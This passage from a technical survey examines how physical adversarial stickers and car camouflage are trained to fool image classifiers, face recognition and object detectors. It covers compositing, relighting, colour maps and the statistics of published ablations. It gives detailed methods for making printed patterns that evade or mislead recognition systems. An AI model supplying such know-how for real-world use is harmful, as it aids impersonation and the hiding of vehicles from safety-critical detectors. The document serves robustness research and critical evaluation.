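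Unlike the pipeline of Oslund and colleagues, FaceAdv needs no separate 3D model, because R-Net has learned what faces look like in general. Oslund and colleagues have to reconstruct each object first, because no such network is available for every mug, lock or monitor. FaceAdv also trains a second neural network to produce the stickers, instead of adjusting their colours directly. The gradient passes through the composite in the same way but continues into that network's weights.

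Before placing each sticker on the face, Shen and colleagues randomly change its size by up to 10%, rotate it by up to 10 degrees and move it a few pixels to allow for mistakes in attaching it. Oslund and colleagues move the virtual camera instead. Changing the sticker allows rotations that a camera limited to $\rho$, $\theta$ and $\phi$ cannot produce. FaceAdv also adjusts the sticker's brightness to match the estimated lighting, a simple form of relighting.

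Tests on composites still overestimated how well printed stickers would work. In one experiment, the stickers had to make a system identify the wearer as a specific other person. On composites, they succeeded in 63.17%, 88.67% and 94.50% of attempts against three face recognition systems. With printed stickers in front of a camera, the rates were 4.17%, 29.17% and 54.17%.

The printed stickers did much better when any wrong identity counted as a success. Two systems failed every time, both on composites and in front of the camera, and the success rate against the third fell from 84% on composites to 75% on camera. Shen and colleagues take the good physical results as evidence that their compositing is realistic. But a sticker that is stronger than it needs to be can lose much of its strength and still succeed every time, and results on the harder task suggest that these stickers did lose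 a lot.

The physical rates are also less exact than they look. The researchers extracted about 110 video frames for each volunteer, but every rate in the main physical comparison is a multiple of one eighth or one twenty-fourth, so the rates are probably based on counts of people, or pairs of people, rather than frames. With eight people, one person can change a rate by 12.5 percentage points, which is more than the fall from 84% to 75%.

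Shen and colleagues preferred overlaid stickers to fully rendered faces because the images kept more detail, but they did not print stickers trained both ways to compare them. Oslund and colleagues later printed stickers trained on composites and on renderings, and those trained on composites worked better.

### Faults in composites and how they show

A composite that looks convincing can still skew the optimisation. Yuan and Zhang note that small errors in colour, edge alignment or placement between views can change a model's behaviour even when a person doesn't notice them. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026), which pastes objects into generated scenes, lists the common faults as mismatched light, shadows and colour at the edges, and sometimes wrong scale or perspective. Visual inspection found no gross faults in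 that study, but it had no labelled set of composites to test for subtler ones.

If the camera pose is wrong, the sticker shifts on the object from one view to the next. This is easiest to notice by looking through the composites in order of viewing angle and comparing the sticker with a fixed mark on the object, such as a logo or the base of a handle. A real sticker stays the same distance from the mark, allowing for perspective. If the sticker drifts, at least some of the poses are wrong. A pose can be wrong even when the silhouette matches well, as the mug with the hidden handle shows.

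Random shifts can keep a sticker effective despite small pose errors, but large shifts limit how effective it can be in its real position. This is because the optimiser has to find colours that also work in many wrong positions and at many wrong slants.

A related fault is a sticker that floats off the surface. Oslund and colleagues make the sticker part of the 3D model's texture, so it cannot separate from the model, but it will seem to float if the model is larger than the real object. Yuan and Zhang had this problem when they added stickers to scenes made of coloured blobs. A sticker could look right in one view while lying in front of the object or behind it. Thin objects such as road signs were especially prone to this, because a small error in depth could put the sticker on the background. Yuan and Zhang fitted a plane to the front of the object and limited how far the sticker's blobs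 could move from that plane.

Hard edges show as a jagged or unnaturally sharp border when a tester enlarges the image. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017), which trained detectors on images with pasted objects, reports that edge artifacts looked subtle but substantially reduced the detectors' performance. Training on several copies of each scene that differed only in how the edges were blended improved average precision by 8 points over no blending. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) later confirmed that plain pasting gave the worst results and that a mixture of four blending methods gave the best.

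Those experiments trained the vision model, whereas sticker training leaves it fixed, so the 8 points don't apply to stickers. The risk in sticker training is that the sticker's colours could come to depend on a sharp border that no camera will record. Strong blending would be a poor fix. Gradient-domain blending, for example, alters the pasted object's colours to make them change smoothly across the boundary. A printed sticker has a real edge and keeps its own colours up to it, so a mask with a soft edge about one pixel wide is closer to what a camera records.

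Missing occlusion is easy to see: the sticker appears on top of something that should hide it, such as the fingers holding the mug. The renderer knows about the mug's handle if the 3D model includes one, but it knows nothing about a hand, a spoon or a plant in front of the object. If $O_p$ is the share of pixel $p$ that such things hide, the program can replace the sticker mask with

$$M'_P=M_P\odot(1-O)$$

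and use $1-M'_P$ for the photograph. This too is an addition to the published formula. Without it, the optimiser trains on a sticker that is more visible than the real one would be, and the vision model also loses sight of the fingers.

A sticker that is brighter than its surroundings seems to glow. Suppose white paper in a dimly lit photograph has a brightness of 0.50. A printed sticker in the same light can't be much brighter than the paper unless it reflects a lamp, so a rendered sticker at 0.80 is physically impossible there. The published formula would still copy it into the image unchanged. The same fault occurs on a smaller scale when a shadow crosses the mug but stops at the sticker's edge.

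*UniTexture* (2026), another study of attacks on robots, corrects such mismatches before optimisation. It compares renderings of each object in its original colours with ordinary images of it, and adjusts the renderer until the two agree. A tester can make a similar check by rendering the mug without a sticker and comparing its colours with the photograph. If they differ greatly, the rendering needs relighting before training.

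If the training photographs show the object from too few views, the sticker works less well at certain angles when tested on photographs not used in training, even though no single composite has a visible fault. With 12 photographs evenly spaced around a mug, neighbouring views are 30 degrees apart, and a new camera position can be 15 degrees from the nearest one. The random shifts do not supply the missing views, because the object and its background stay as they were photographed.

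If part of the sticker faced away from the camera in every photograph, that part received no gradient from the vision model. In the finished sticker, its colours will still resemble the ones the optimiser started with, smoothed a little by the penalty on rough patterns.

Yuan and Zhang optimised each sticker from a single view, and the printed stickers' success varied with both angle and distance. Within a metre, they succeeded in 62.57% of photographs taken at angles below 15 degrees, 30.22% of those between 15 and 45 degrees, and almost none at wider angles. At one to three metres, however, they succeeded in 66.89% of photographs taken beyond 45 degrees, slightly more than in those below 15 degrees. The tests covered only seven scenes, so a few objects could account for the reversal. Still, a tester who checks a sticker at one distance cannot assume that the same angles will be weak at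 another.

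## What compositing gained in tests with printed stickers

In 2022 Oslund and colleagues tested their pipeline with an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time to see how much each part matters. They made stickers for a phone, a combination lock, a coffee mug, a sea turtle and a computer monitor, using 7 to 16 training photographs of each object. They printed the stickers, photographed them on the objects, and counted how many photographs the Inception v3 classifier got wrong.

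The full pipeline trains stickers on composites. One variant uses renderings instead of photographs, another uses no 3D model, and a third leaves out the random noise and camera shifts. The table gives the attack success rates in percent, and its last row averages the five objects.

| Object | No sticker | Composites (full pipeline) | Renderings only | No 3D model | No random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
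| Phone | 8.5 | 98.2 | 86.1 | 15.9 | 22.4 |
| Lock | 0.3 | 99.7 | 72.7 | 35.4 | 75.4 |
| Mug | 3.2 | 88.4 | 56.1 | 8.6 | 20.4 |
| Turtle | 2.7 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 15.6 | 18.3 |
| Monitor | 0.0 | 88.4 | 82.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 2.9 | 94.9 | 79.4 | 15.9 | 27.8 |

Stickers trained on composites fooled the classifier more often than those trained on renderings for all five objects, by an average of 15.5 percentage points. The gap ranged from 0.6 points for the turtle to 32.3 for the mug. The classifier still recognised the object in 20.6% of photographs with a sticker trained on renderings, but in only about a quarter as many (5.1%) with a sticker trained on composites.

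### How certain the gap is

Oslund and colleagues give neither error bars nor the number of test photographs. The only clue to that number is the 0.3% of photographs in which the classifier misread the lock without a sticker. If that percentage is the number of errors divided by the number of photographs, there were at least 286 photographs, because one error in 285 would round to 0.4%.

If every figure came from 300 independent photographs, the margin of error on the gap would be about 7 points for the mug and 6 for the monitor. The mug's gap of 32.3 points is far too large to be due to sampling chance, but the monitor's gap of 5.7 points could be, and the turtle's gap of 0.6 points would amount to two photographs. The real margins are probably wider, because photographs of one object from neighbouring angles resemble each other.

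Taking more photographs of the same five objects would not show how large the gap is for other objects. The five gaps have a standard deviation of 13.6 points, so a 95% confidence interval for the average gap is

$$15.5\pm2.78\times\frac{13.6}{\sqrt{5}}=15.5\pm16.9$$

or about −1 to 32 points. This treats the five objects as a random sample, which they weren't. Composites did win five times out of five, which would happen by chance once in 32 times if the two kinds of training were equally good. So compositing probably helps, but five objects are too few to say by how much.

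Luck in training may also have contributed, because two runs of the same training can produce stickers of different strength. Oslund and colleagues don't report any repeat runs.

### Why the gap may differ between objects

Oslund and colleagues don't explain why the gap was so much larger for the mug and the lock, so any explanation is conjecture. Both kinds of training use a rendered sticker, so errors in its shape or colour should weaken both kinds of sticker. The training images differ in the rest of the object and the background.

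Shiny and plain surfaces are hard to reconstruct from photographs, and the surface of a lock or a glazed mug may be both. If the reconstruction is poor, the rendered mug looks less like a mug, and a fairly weak sticker can fool the classifier during training. The same sticker then fails on the real mug, which is easier to recognise. But phones and monitors are shiny too, and their gaps were only 12.1 and 5.7 points, perhaps because their flat shapes are easier to reconstruct.

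The turtle's gap may be small because both stickers succeeded almost every time, so their success rates could not differ by much. The turtle may also be easy to misclassify. Athalye and colleagues note that the classifier's labels include five kinds of turtle, and they accepted any of them as correct. If Oslund and colleagues accepted only one, a sticker could succeed by making the classifier name the wrong kind of turtle. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the sticker made without a 3D model succeeded on the turtle only 15.6% of the time.

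A further ablation could separate the effect of photographing the object from that of photographing the background, by training one sticker on photographed objects in front of rendered backgrounds and another on rendered objects in front of photographed backgrounds. Some evidence from vehicle camouflage suggests that a better background isn't enough. *ACTIVE* (2023) describes a camouflage called FCA, whose training images showed a crudely rendered car in front of a simulated town. The camouflage hid the car in those images, but a detector found the car with high confidence when a more realistic simulator rendered the whole scene.

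### Views and random variation mattered more

Switching to renderings lowered average success to 79.4%, while removing the random variation lowered it to 27.8% and removing the 3D model lowered it to 15.9%. A tester who can't composite would therefore do better with varied renderings from many angles than with a few photographs and flat stickers.

The lock is an exception. Composites without random variation achieved 75.4%, slightly more than renderings with it.

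Optimising patterns over varied renderings had already worked well against Inception v3 in 2017. The classifier misclassified a turtle printed by Athalye and colleagues in 98 of 100 photographs and their baseball in 90. However, their patterns covered the whole object, so the optimiser could alter much more surface than a sticker offers.

It's unclear why the variant without a 3D model did so badly, because Oslund and colleagues describe it only as training without 3D models. Presumably they placed flat stickers in the photographs by hand, in which case the poor performance could come from fewer views, the wrong sticker shape, or both.

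The three losses of 15.5, 79.1 and 67.1 points add up to far more than the 94.9% that the full pipeline achieved, so they also can't be treated as each part's share of the total. The parts evidently depend on one another. For example, random variation may stop the optimiser from exploiting some of the renderer's faults, and removing it would then widen the gap between renderings and composites. The ablation did not include renderings without random variation, so it can't show whether this happens.

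The failed stickers can serve as a rough substitute for the control stickers that Shrestha and colleagues used. On the monitor, the sticker trained without random variation succeeded in 2.5% of photographs. If it had the same size and position as the successful sticker, then nearly all of the successful sticker's 88.4% success rate came from its colours rather than from covering the screen. The result for the lock is less clear, because even its weakest sticker succeeded 35.4% of the time.

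### Other classifiers

Oslund and colleagues also tested their stickers on four classifiers that they had not used in training. The average success rate was 83.2% on ResNet, 84.8% on MNASNet, 83.8% on ResNeXt and 56.0% on DenseNet. Individual results varied widely. The monitor's sticker, for example, fooled ResNeXt in 99.7% of photographs and DenseNet in 10.1%.

All five classifiers are convolutional networks, so the results don't cover vision transformers. The study also reports no such test for stickers trained on renderings, so composites might have a larger advantage on unfamiliar classifiers, or none.

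### A later comparison on a model car

No one appears to have published a replication of the ablation or another direct comparison of renderings and photographic composites using printed stickers. Some studies have tested more objects without making this comparison. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (2023) reports tests on 20 printed objects filmed in front of three backgrounds, but the researchers had optimised all the patterns against a white background.

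The closest later test is in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025). The researchers trained a partial camouflage for a car on composites in which a differentiable renderer drew the camouflage and the more realistic CARLA simulator drew the rest of the car and the street. They trained a second camouflage on the differentiable renderer's images alone. They then printed both, attached them to a 1:20 model car on a turntable, and measured how often six detectors found the car, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

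| Detector | Plain car | Simple renderings only | Composites | Gain from composites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 81.8% | 50.0% | 9.1% | 40.9 points |
| YOLOv3 | 62.5% | 78.4% | 1.1% | 77.3 points |
| SSD | 84.1% | 77.3% | 70.5% | 6.8 points |
| DETR | 80.7% | 39.8% | 20.5% | 19.3 points |
| DINO | 58.0% | 31.8% | 12.5% | 19.3 points |
| DDQ | 78.4% | 28.4% | 14.8% | 13.6 points |

Composites again did better on every detector, including the transformer-based DETR and DINO. The average gain was 29.5 points, but only 20.0 without YOLOv3. YOLOv3 detected the car more often with the camouflage trained on simple renderings than with no camouflage.

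The video of each full turn contained about 840 frames, but every rate in the table matches a whole number out of 88, so the researchers probably scored 88 frames. If so, SSD's gain is a difference of only six frames. The researchers also tested all six detectors on the same two camouflages on the same car, so the six results aren't independent.

This test supports the idea that the unpainted parts of a training image should look real. It doesn't show what photographs would add, because the realistic parts came from a simulator. Keeping the flat print from stretching on the curved car mattered about as much as realism here. Without that step, the detectors found the car in 51.7% of frames on average, almost the same as with simple renderings (51.0%).

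### New backgrounds and errors without a sticker

Oslund and colleagues also tested whether the photographs in the composites need varied backgrounds. They trained one set of stickers on photographs with a white background and another on photographs with various backgrounds, then tested both on a well-lit patterned bed with a map behind it and on a black table in a dim kitchen.

Without any sticker, Inception v3 misclassified between 5.0% and 50.6% of the photographs of each object in these places, compared with at most 8.5% in the ablation. The raw success rates include those errors.

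There are two simple corrections. Let $b$ be the share of photographs misread without a sticker and $r$ the share misread with one. Subtracting gives $r-b$, the number of extra errors. A tester may instead want $c$, the share of otherwise readable photographs that the sticker spoils. It is at least

$$c\ge\frac{r-b}{1-b}$$

This is a minimum because it assumes that the sticker corrects none of the errors the classifier makes without it. If the sticker does correct some, it must cause more new errors to reach the same $r$.

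| Place and object | No sticker | White backgrounds: raw | Varied backgrounds: raw | White backgrounds: minimum $c$ | Varied backgrounds: minimum $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed, phone | 28.0% | 82.8% | 96.8% | 76.1% | 95.6% |
| Bed, lock | 50.6% | 92.2% | 93.5% | 84.2% | 86.8% |
| Bed, mug | 13.4% | 77.9% | 98.2% | 74.5% | 97.9% |
| Bed, turtle | 34.2% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Bed, monitor | 5.0% | 93.2% | 96.5% | 92.8% | 96.3% |
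| Kitchen, phone | 47.9% | 83.8% | 95.6% | 68.9% | 91.6% |
| Kitchen, lock | 40.8% | 79.6% | 71.3% | 65.5% | 51.5% |
| Kitchen, mug | 50.1% | 80.4% | 78.3% | 60.7% | 56.5% |
| Kitchen, turtle | 26.2% | 87.0% | 94.6% | 82.4% | 92.7% |
| Kitchen, monitor | 33.4% | 57.3% | 70.9% | 35.9% | 56.3% |

Varied backgrounds helped in eight of the ten cases. They raised average raw success from 89.1% to 97.0% on the bed and from 77.6% to 82.1% in the kitchen. The two exceptions were the lock and the mug in the kitchen, which lost 8.3 and 2.1 points. The mug's loss is small enough to be due to chance.

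Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the difference between two stickers tested in the same place, because it lowers both scores by the same amount. Using the minimum $c$ widens the difference, and the lock's loss in the kitchen grows from 8.3 to 14.0 points. In the ablation, where the classifier made few errors of its own, the same correction raises the average gap between composites and renderings only from 15.5 to 16.0 points.

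The correction matters more when comparing the two places. For stickers trained on varied backgrounds, average raw success was 15 points lower in the kitchen than on the bed, but the average minimum $c$ was 26 points lower. The classifier made more errors of its own in the kitchen, so raw success understated how much weaker the stickers were there.

Poor light is a plausible cause of that weakness. The pipeline does not relight the sticker, so training can cover many backgrounds without ever showing the sticker's colours in dim light.

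## Matching the sticker's colour and light to the photograph

A composite can put a sticker in exactly the right place and still show it in colours that no camera would record, because those colours have not passed through the printer, the light in the room or the camera. Adding the printer and the camera to the earlier formula $I=\rho E+R$ gives the recorded value for one colour channel, which is roughly

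$$c=g\big(E\,\pi(s)+R\big)$$

where $s$ is the value in the sticker file and $\pi(s)$ is the share of light that the printed colour scatters. As before, $E$ is the incoming light and $R$ the mirror-like reflection. The function $g$ stands for the camera, which turns light into pixel values and adjusts its own exposure and colour balance. A composite without relighting, like those of Oslund and colleagues, simply sets $c=s$. The cheapest correction replaces the whole chain with a straight line, while costlier ones measure parts of it.

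### Relighting with two numbers

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022; revised 2023) is a benchmark built from street photographs. For each of its 14,651 traffic signs, it stores the data needed to place and relight a sticker.

Traffic signs are flat, so placing the sticker doesn't require a 3D model. A program traces the sign's outline and fits an ellipse to it, or a polygon if the ellipse fits badly. Four points on that shape determine a perspective transform, which maps a flat picture onto a flat surface seen from any angle. Triangular signs have only three such points, so their stickers are placed with an affine transform, which can stretch and slant the sticker but can't make its far edge shorter than its near edge. The researchers checked all the results by eye and corrected the errors.

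For relighting, the program collects the red, green and blue values of all the sign's pixels into one list. It takes the 20th percentile, $q_{20}$, which is the value that 20% of the list falls below, and the 80th percentile, $q_{80}$. A sticker colour $P$ then becomes

$$P_{\text{relit}}=\alpha P+\beta,\qquad \beta=q_{20},\qquad \alpha=q_{80}-q_{20}$$

If the 20th percentile is 0.15 and the 80th is 0.55, then $\beta=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.40$. Black in the sticker file (0) becomes 0.15, white (1) becomes 0.55, and every contrast in the pattern shrinks to 40%. The gradient shrinks by the same factor, because raising a sticker colour by 0.01 raises the composite by only 0.004. The optimiser therefore has to find a pattern that works at low contrast.

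Percentiles are safer than the darkest and brightest pixels, which could come from dirt or a glint. But the method assumes that the object has plenty of both dark and light areas, as traffic signs usually do. If a plain white mug has percentiles of 0.50 and 0.56, $\alpha$ is only 0.06 and a black sticker comes out light grey. To use the method on such a mug, a tester would need something in the photograph with known black and white areas.

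The same line is also used for all three colour channels. Fitting each channel separately would give the wrong result on a red sign, where the blue values are low because of the paint, not the light. But a single line can't reproduce a colour cast. Under a yellow lamp, white paper may measure 0.60 in red and 0.40 in blue in the photograph, but the relit sticker's white has the same value in both.

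### How realistic the relit stickers were

Hingun and colleagues tested how realistic their method was on 44 pairs of photographs, taken of 11 real signs in four places with different light. Each pair showed a sign with and without a printed sticker. They added a digital sticker to the photograph without one and compared it with the printed sticker in the other.

The error in the positions of the sticker's corners was 1.13 with the perspective transform, 1.35 with an affine transform and 1.72 with only shifting and scaling. People had marked the reference points on the signs by hand, so these figures do not include errors from finding the points automatically.

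The chosen relighting method had an average colour error of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. The next-best methods, which fitted a curve to matching pixels or matched the average and spread of the pixel values, scored 0.113, 0.117 and 0.118. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation between photographs, which was about 0.035. The researchers chose the percentiles using the same 44 pairs, so 0.110 may slightly understate the error. The test supports using a simple method, but it doesn't show that this one is the most accurate.

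An error of 0.110 is still about 28 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and more than a quarter of the 0.40 difference between black and white in the worked example. Some of the error probably comes from the printer, because the reference was a photograph of a real print.

### What happened without relighting

The researchers then changed one part of the simulation at a time and measured how well two detectors found signs with stickers on them. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 100, where a lower score means a more effective sticker.

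| Simulation | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective transform, 20th and 80th percentiles | 53.2 | 47.4 |
| Affine transform | 51.1 | 47.2 |
| Shift and scale only | 49.9 | 46.0 |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | 47.4 | 41.7 |
| 10th and 90th percentiles | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| 30th and 70th percentiles | 53.3 | 50.4 |
| No relighting | 39.3 | 30.6 |

Leaving out the relighting raised the measured attack success by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. Using the simpler placement methods had a much smaller effect. Hingun and colleagues see the missing relighting as one reason why earlier simulated tests, including those on synthetic signs, overstated the success of stickers.

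The percentile rows suggest that contrast is responsible, since the detectors' scores fall when the percentiles are further apart and the sticker has more contrast. A tester could therefore make the same sticker look stronger or weaker by choosing different percentiles, unless they base the choice on photographs of real prints.

Two methods with almost the same average colour error can still lead to different estimates of the threat. Two of the rival methods had errors of 0.117 and 0.118, but Faster R-CNN scored 49.0 with the first and 52.3 with the second.

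All of these figures come from changing the test images. They show how relighting affects the measurement gap, but not whether a sticker trained with relighting works better in print. A fair test would require training one sticker with relighting and one without, then printing both.

### Colour maps from printed samples

A printer changes some colours more than others, so a straight line with a single contrast setting cannot describe its effect. On the chart that Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned, the median difference between the requested and the printed colour was 14.4 on CIEDE2000, a scale of perceived colour difference on which trained observers can just notice a difference of about 1. Chroma, a colour's distance from grey, fell from an average of 60.1 to 32.7. The change is uneven because bright greens and blues have much more chroma to lose than greys.

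A colour map adjusts each colour separately. In *TRAP* (2026), a study of attacks on models that control robots, the researchers printed a board of known colours and photographed it. They trained a small neural network to convert each colour in the file into the colour in the photograph, then applied it to the sticker before placing the sticker in the training image. If two different greens look the same once printed, a good map gives them the same value, so the optimiser can't produce a sticker that depends on the difference between them. The composites looked more like photographs of the printed sticker, but visual similarity is weaker evidence than a measured error.

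Photographing the board captures the printer, the light and the camera together, so the map applies only to similar light and the same camera. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) reports that a printed sticker's appearance depended heavily on the surroundings and the camera. Scanning a chart mainly measures the printer, and the result can be reused elsewhere, but another method has to account for the scene's light. Shrestha and colleagues combined their ink measurements with random variation in the paper, the shine and the light.

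Cameras complicate colour matching because they adjust automatically. *SLAP* (2020), which used a projector instead of printed stickers, also fitted a colour model to camera measurements. The camera took a few frames to settle after each new colour appeared, so a colour map based on the first frame could be wrong even for the scene in which it was made.

The map has to be applied during sticker training, not as a correction afterwards. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports that finished patterns worked no better than ordinary reference patterns after researchers replaced their colours with another palette. A new palette is a much bigger change than most printing errors, but the result shows how closely a pattern can depend on the colours used in training.

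### Learning the whole printing process

In *Connecting the Digital and Physical World* (2019), Jan, Messou and colleagues trained a larger network to imitate printing and photography together. They printed 200 ordinary pictures, photographed the prints, and taught the network to turn each original file into the photograph of its print. Such a network can learn to reproduce blur and lost detail as well as changes in colour.

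They used it for attacks that slightly change every pixel of a picture, not for stickers. They printed and photographed 102 new pictures, and the classifier gave 91% of them the wrong label they had chosen. The rate was 78% with EOT alone and 55% with RP2, an earlier method that trains on photographs of the unaltered print. The advantage over EOT remained with a different phone (90% against 68%) and narrowed with a different printer (97% against 91%).

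It isn't clear that accurate imitation produced the gain. Jan and colleagues passed only the original picture through the network and added the adversarial changes afterwards, so the optimisation didn't account for how printing would alter those changes. When they started from real photographs of the prints instead of the network's imitations, the success rate was 84%. With a second network, whose images were closer to the real photographs, it was 85%.

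With 102 pictures, gaps of 6 or 7 points could be due to chance, and they don't show that a closer imitation made the attack stronger. The researchers suggest that the network removed some of the picture's features, which made the picture easier to misclassify. If so, that advantage would not carry over to a composite, where the photograph of the object is left unchanged.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) avoids modelling the printer by computing the loss from the model's outputs on printed and photographed images. This matters most for faint patterns. Changes of at most 16 steps out of 255 did not survive printing when computed digitally, but many of those computed with the physical images reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. The method requires someone to print and photograph images during training.

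### Shading from the photograph

The photograph already records how light falls on the object, including where it is bright and where it is in shade. If the program knows the object's own colour, it can transfer that shading to the sticker:

$$c_p=B_p\,\frac{\rho_s}{\rho_o}$$

Here $B_p$ is the light recorded at pixel $p$, and $\rho_o$ and $\rho_s$ are the shares of light that the object's surface and the printed sticker scatter, respectively. Suppose a white mug scatters 0.80 of the light and a grey sticker 0.40. The sticker gets a value of 0.30 where the mug has 0.60 in the photograph, and 0.10 in the shade, where the mug has 0.20.

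The calculation needs values proportional to the amount of light. Cameras normally store values that are not, so the program first has to convert them back. The calculation also needs $\rho_o$ at every point, which is easy to get for a plain mug but difficult for a patterned one, because a small misalignment between the 3D model and the photograph would leave a faint trace of the pattern on the sticker.

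### Measured light and differential rendering

A tester can also measure the light in the scene. Debevec (1998), in *Rendering Synthetic Objects into Real Scenes*, placed a mirrored ball where the new object would go and photographed the room reflected in it. A renderer then used the photographs to light the object from every direction. With this method, each part of a sticker is lit according to the direction it faces, and a glossy sticker can reflect the room's actual lamps.

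A single photograph of the ball can't capture the full range of brightness in a room, because light sources are often hundreds or thousands of times brighter than everything else and an ordinary photograph cuts them off at its maximum value. Debevec therefore combined photographs with exposures ranging from 1/4 to 1/10,000 of a second. When he used a single exposure instead, the brightest areas had only about 2% of their true brightness, and matt objects came out far too dark.

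An added object also changes its surroundings, for example by casting a shadow on the table. Debevec handled this with differential rendering. The program renders a model of the nearby surfaces twice, with and without the new object, and adds the difference to the photograph:

$$L_{\text{final}}=L_{\text{photo}}+(L_{\text{with}}-L_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose a point on the table has a brightness of 0.50 in the photograph. The renderer gives 0.60 without the object and 0.45 with it, a drop of 0.15, so the final value is $0.50-0.15=0.35$. The rendered brightness of the bare table was too high, but most of that error cancels out in the subtraction. Where the object makes no difference to the rendering, the photograph stays unchanged.

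The cancellation has limits. If the table has a dark stripe with a value of 0.10 that is missing from the model, the same shadow gives $-0.05$, which is impossible. Debevec suggests multiplying by the ratio of the two renderings instead:

$$L_{\text{final}}=L_{\text{photo}}\,\frac{L_{\text{with}}}{L_{\text{without}}}$$

The stripe then becomes $0.10\times0.75=0.075$. The shading formula in the previous part applies the same kind of ratio to the sticker, a use that neither Debevec nor Oslund and colleagues tested.

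Differential rendering corrects only the new object's surroundings. The program copies the object itself directly from the rendering, so any error in its colour remains. The measured light is useful for stickers, but the differential step adds little because a thin, flat sticker casts almost no shadow. The step would matter more for a sticker with a lifted corner or a board standing in front of an object. More recent reconstructions of whole scenes can also be relit, which extends the idea to new views.

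### Gloss, shadows and saturated pixels

Gloss is a problem for every method. In two-number relighting, $\beta$ brightens the whole sticker equally, whereas a real highlight is a small bright patch. A colour map records the gloss of the printed board at only one angle. Shading from the photograph copies the object's gloss onto the sticker. If a reflection raises part of the mug from 0.60 to 0.90, a matt grey sticker placed there is rendered at 0.45 instead of 0.30. A renderer with measured light can do better, but only if the tester knows how shiny the print is.

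Two-number relighting cannot reproduce a shadow that covers only part of the sticker. Suppose half the sticker is in shadow, and printed white has a value of 0.80 in the light and 0.30 in the shade. If the relighting sets white to 0.55 everywhere, the lit half is too dark, the shaded half is too bright, and the shadow's edge is missing. A colour map has the same problem unless it also depends on position. Shading taken from the photograph reproduces the shadow correctly. The mirrored ball records light at only one point, so the renderer can draw the shadow's edge only if the 3D scene includes the object that casts it.

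Gradual changes in light are easier to handle. A renderer with measured light reproduces the change from bright to dark across a curved mug lit from one side, but two-number relighting does not. Dividing the object into smaller areas and finding the percentiles in each would help, but a small area is more likely to be plain, which makes $\alpha$ too small.

A saturated pixel has reached the camera's maximum value and no longer records how bright the light was. If bright sun has turned much of a sign pure white, mid-grey on a real sticker might also look nearly white, but two-number relighting would put it halfway between the sign's dark and bright values. Dividing by the object's colour doesn't help, because the true brightness is unknown. It is usually better to retake the photograph with a shorter exposure or leave it out.

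A large white sticker may also cause the camera to shorten its exposure, which darkens the whole picture, including the object. None of the relighting formulas reproduces this darkening, because they keep the photograph's original exposure.

### Why random brightness changes are not enough

EOT often includes random changes of brightness, but without relighting these can miss the value the sticker should have in the photograph. In the worked example with $\alpha=0.40$ and $\beta=0.15$, a sticker value of 0.80 should appear as 0.47. Random changes of up to 20% produce values from 0.64 to 0.96, so training never includes the correct value.

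A wider range would include 0.47, but also many values that are impossible in that photograph, and training the sticker to work at those values usually makes it less effective under the real conditions. The brightness of the sticker and the background would also vary independently, whereas in a real room they dim together. Changing the brightness of the finished composite doesn't solve this, because a sticker that is too bright for its surroundings stays too bright relative to them.

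Colour errors do more harm when a sticker has low contrast. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) reports that random colour errors of up to 20% lowered the success rate of an unrestricted sticker from 89.4% to 83.3%, but that of a sticker limited to a narrow range of brightness from 74.2% to 27.3%. Relighting also narrows a sticker's brightness range, so a sticker trained at full contrast may tolerate random colour errors well in simulation but poorly in a dim room.

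The choice of hues also matters. Shrestha and colleagues compared sets of printable colours that had the same number of colours, lightness and chroma, and differed only in hue. The stickers' success rates, after subtracting those of a control sticker, ranged from 0.035 to 0.136 across the sets. Making all the colours randomly duller or darker would not show which of these sets a given printer resembles.

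Random changes are more useful for covering the errors that remain after a measured match, such as the average error of 0.110 in the road-sign test. Even then, the benefit may be small. When Hingun and colleagues added random colour changes to sticker training that already included relighting, Faster R-CNN missed 15.5% to 16.1% of the signs, compared with 15.4% without the colour changes.

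## Other ways to make the training images realistic

Compositing renders only the sticker and takes everything else from a photograph. Researchers have also tried improving the renderer, rebuilding objects from photographs, and training stickers in front of a real camera. Most of this work concerns car camouflage, probably because driving simulators such as CARLA already supply cars, streets and weather.

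A realistic simulator usually can't compute gradients, so it can show how a sticker looks but not how to improve it. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* describes two early ways around this. One team used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the patterns that score best, but there were too many possible colours to search well. Another team trained a neural network to predict the detector's score for a pattern and optimised the pattern against that prediction, which introduced the imitation errors described earlier.

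### Networks that learn a simulator's light

DTA, a camouflage method from 2022, trains a network to predict the simulator's picture instead of the detector's score. The network learns how the picture changes when the car's colours change. For example, a mid-grey door (0.50) might appear at a brightness of 0.40 in the sun and 0.10 in the shade. From many such examples, the network can learn to draw a lighter door (0.80) at about 0.64 and 0.16. Because gradients can pass through the network, the optimiser can train the camouflage on pictures with lighting close to the simulator's.

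RAUCA (2024) uses a differentiable renderer to draw the camouflage on the car and a separate network, which Hull and colleagues call an environmental feature extractor, to add the effects of light and weather. Because the renderer handles the car's shape, the network only has to learn those effects.

Both methods can reproduce shadows and weather that a basic differentiable renderer leaves out. They need many simulated images to train the network and, like CNCA, probably carry over any errors in the simulator's lighting.

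In the model-car test by Lou and colleagues, printed DTA camouflage lowered YOLOv3's average precision only from 0.913 to 0.833. RAUCA-E2E, a 2025 version of RAUCA, lowered it to 0.345. More realistic lighting in the training images may explain some of that difference, but RAUCA-E2E also changed how the optimiser adjusts the flat pattern, to reduce sampling errors, and the test can't separate the two effects.

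### Two renderers in one image

PAV-Camou, the 2025 method behind the second model-car comparison described earlier, doesn't imitate the simulator at all. It uses CARLA's own picture for everything except the camouflage:

$$I=I_d\odot P+I_p\odot(1-P)$$

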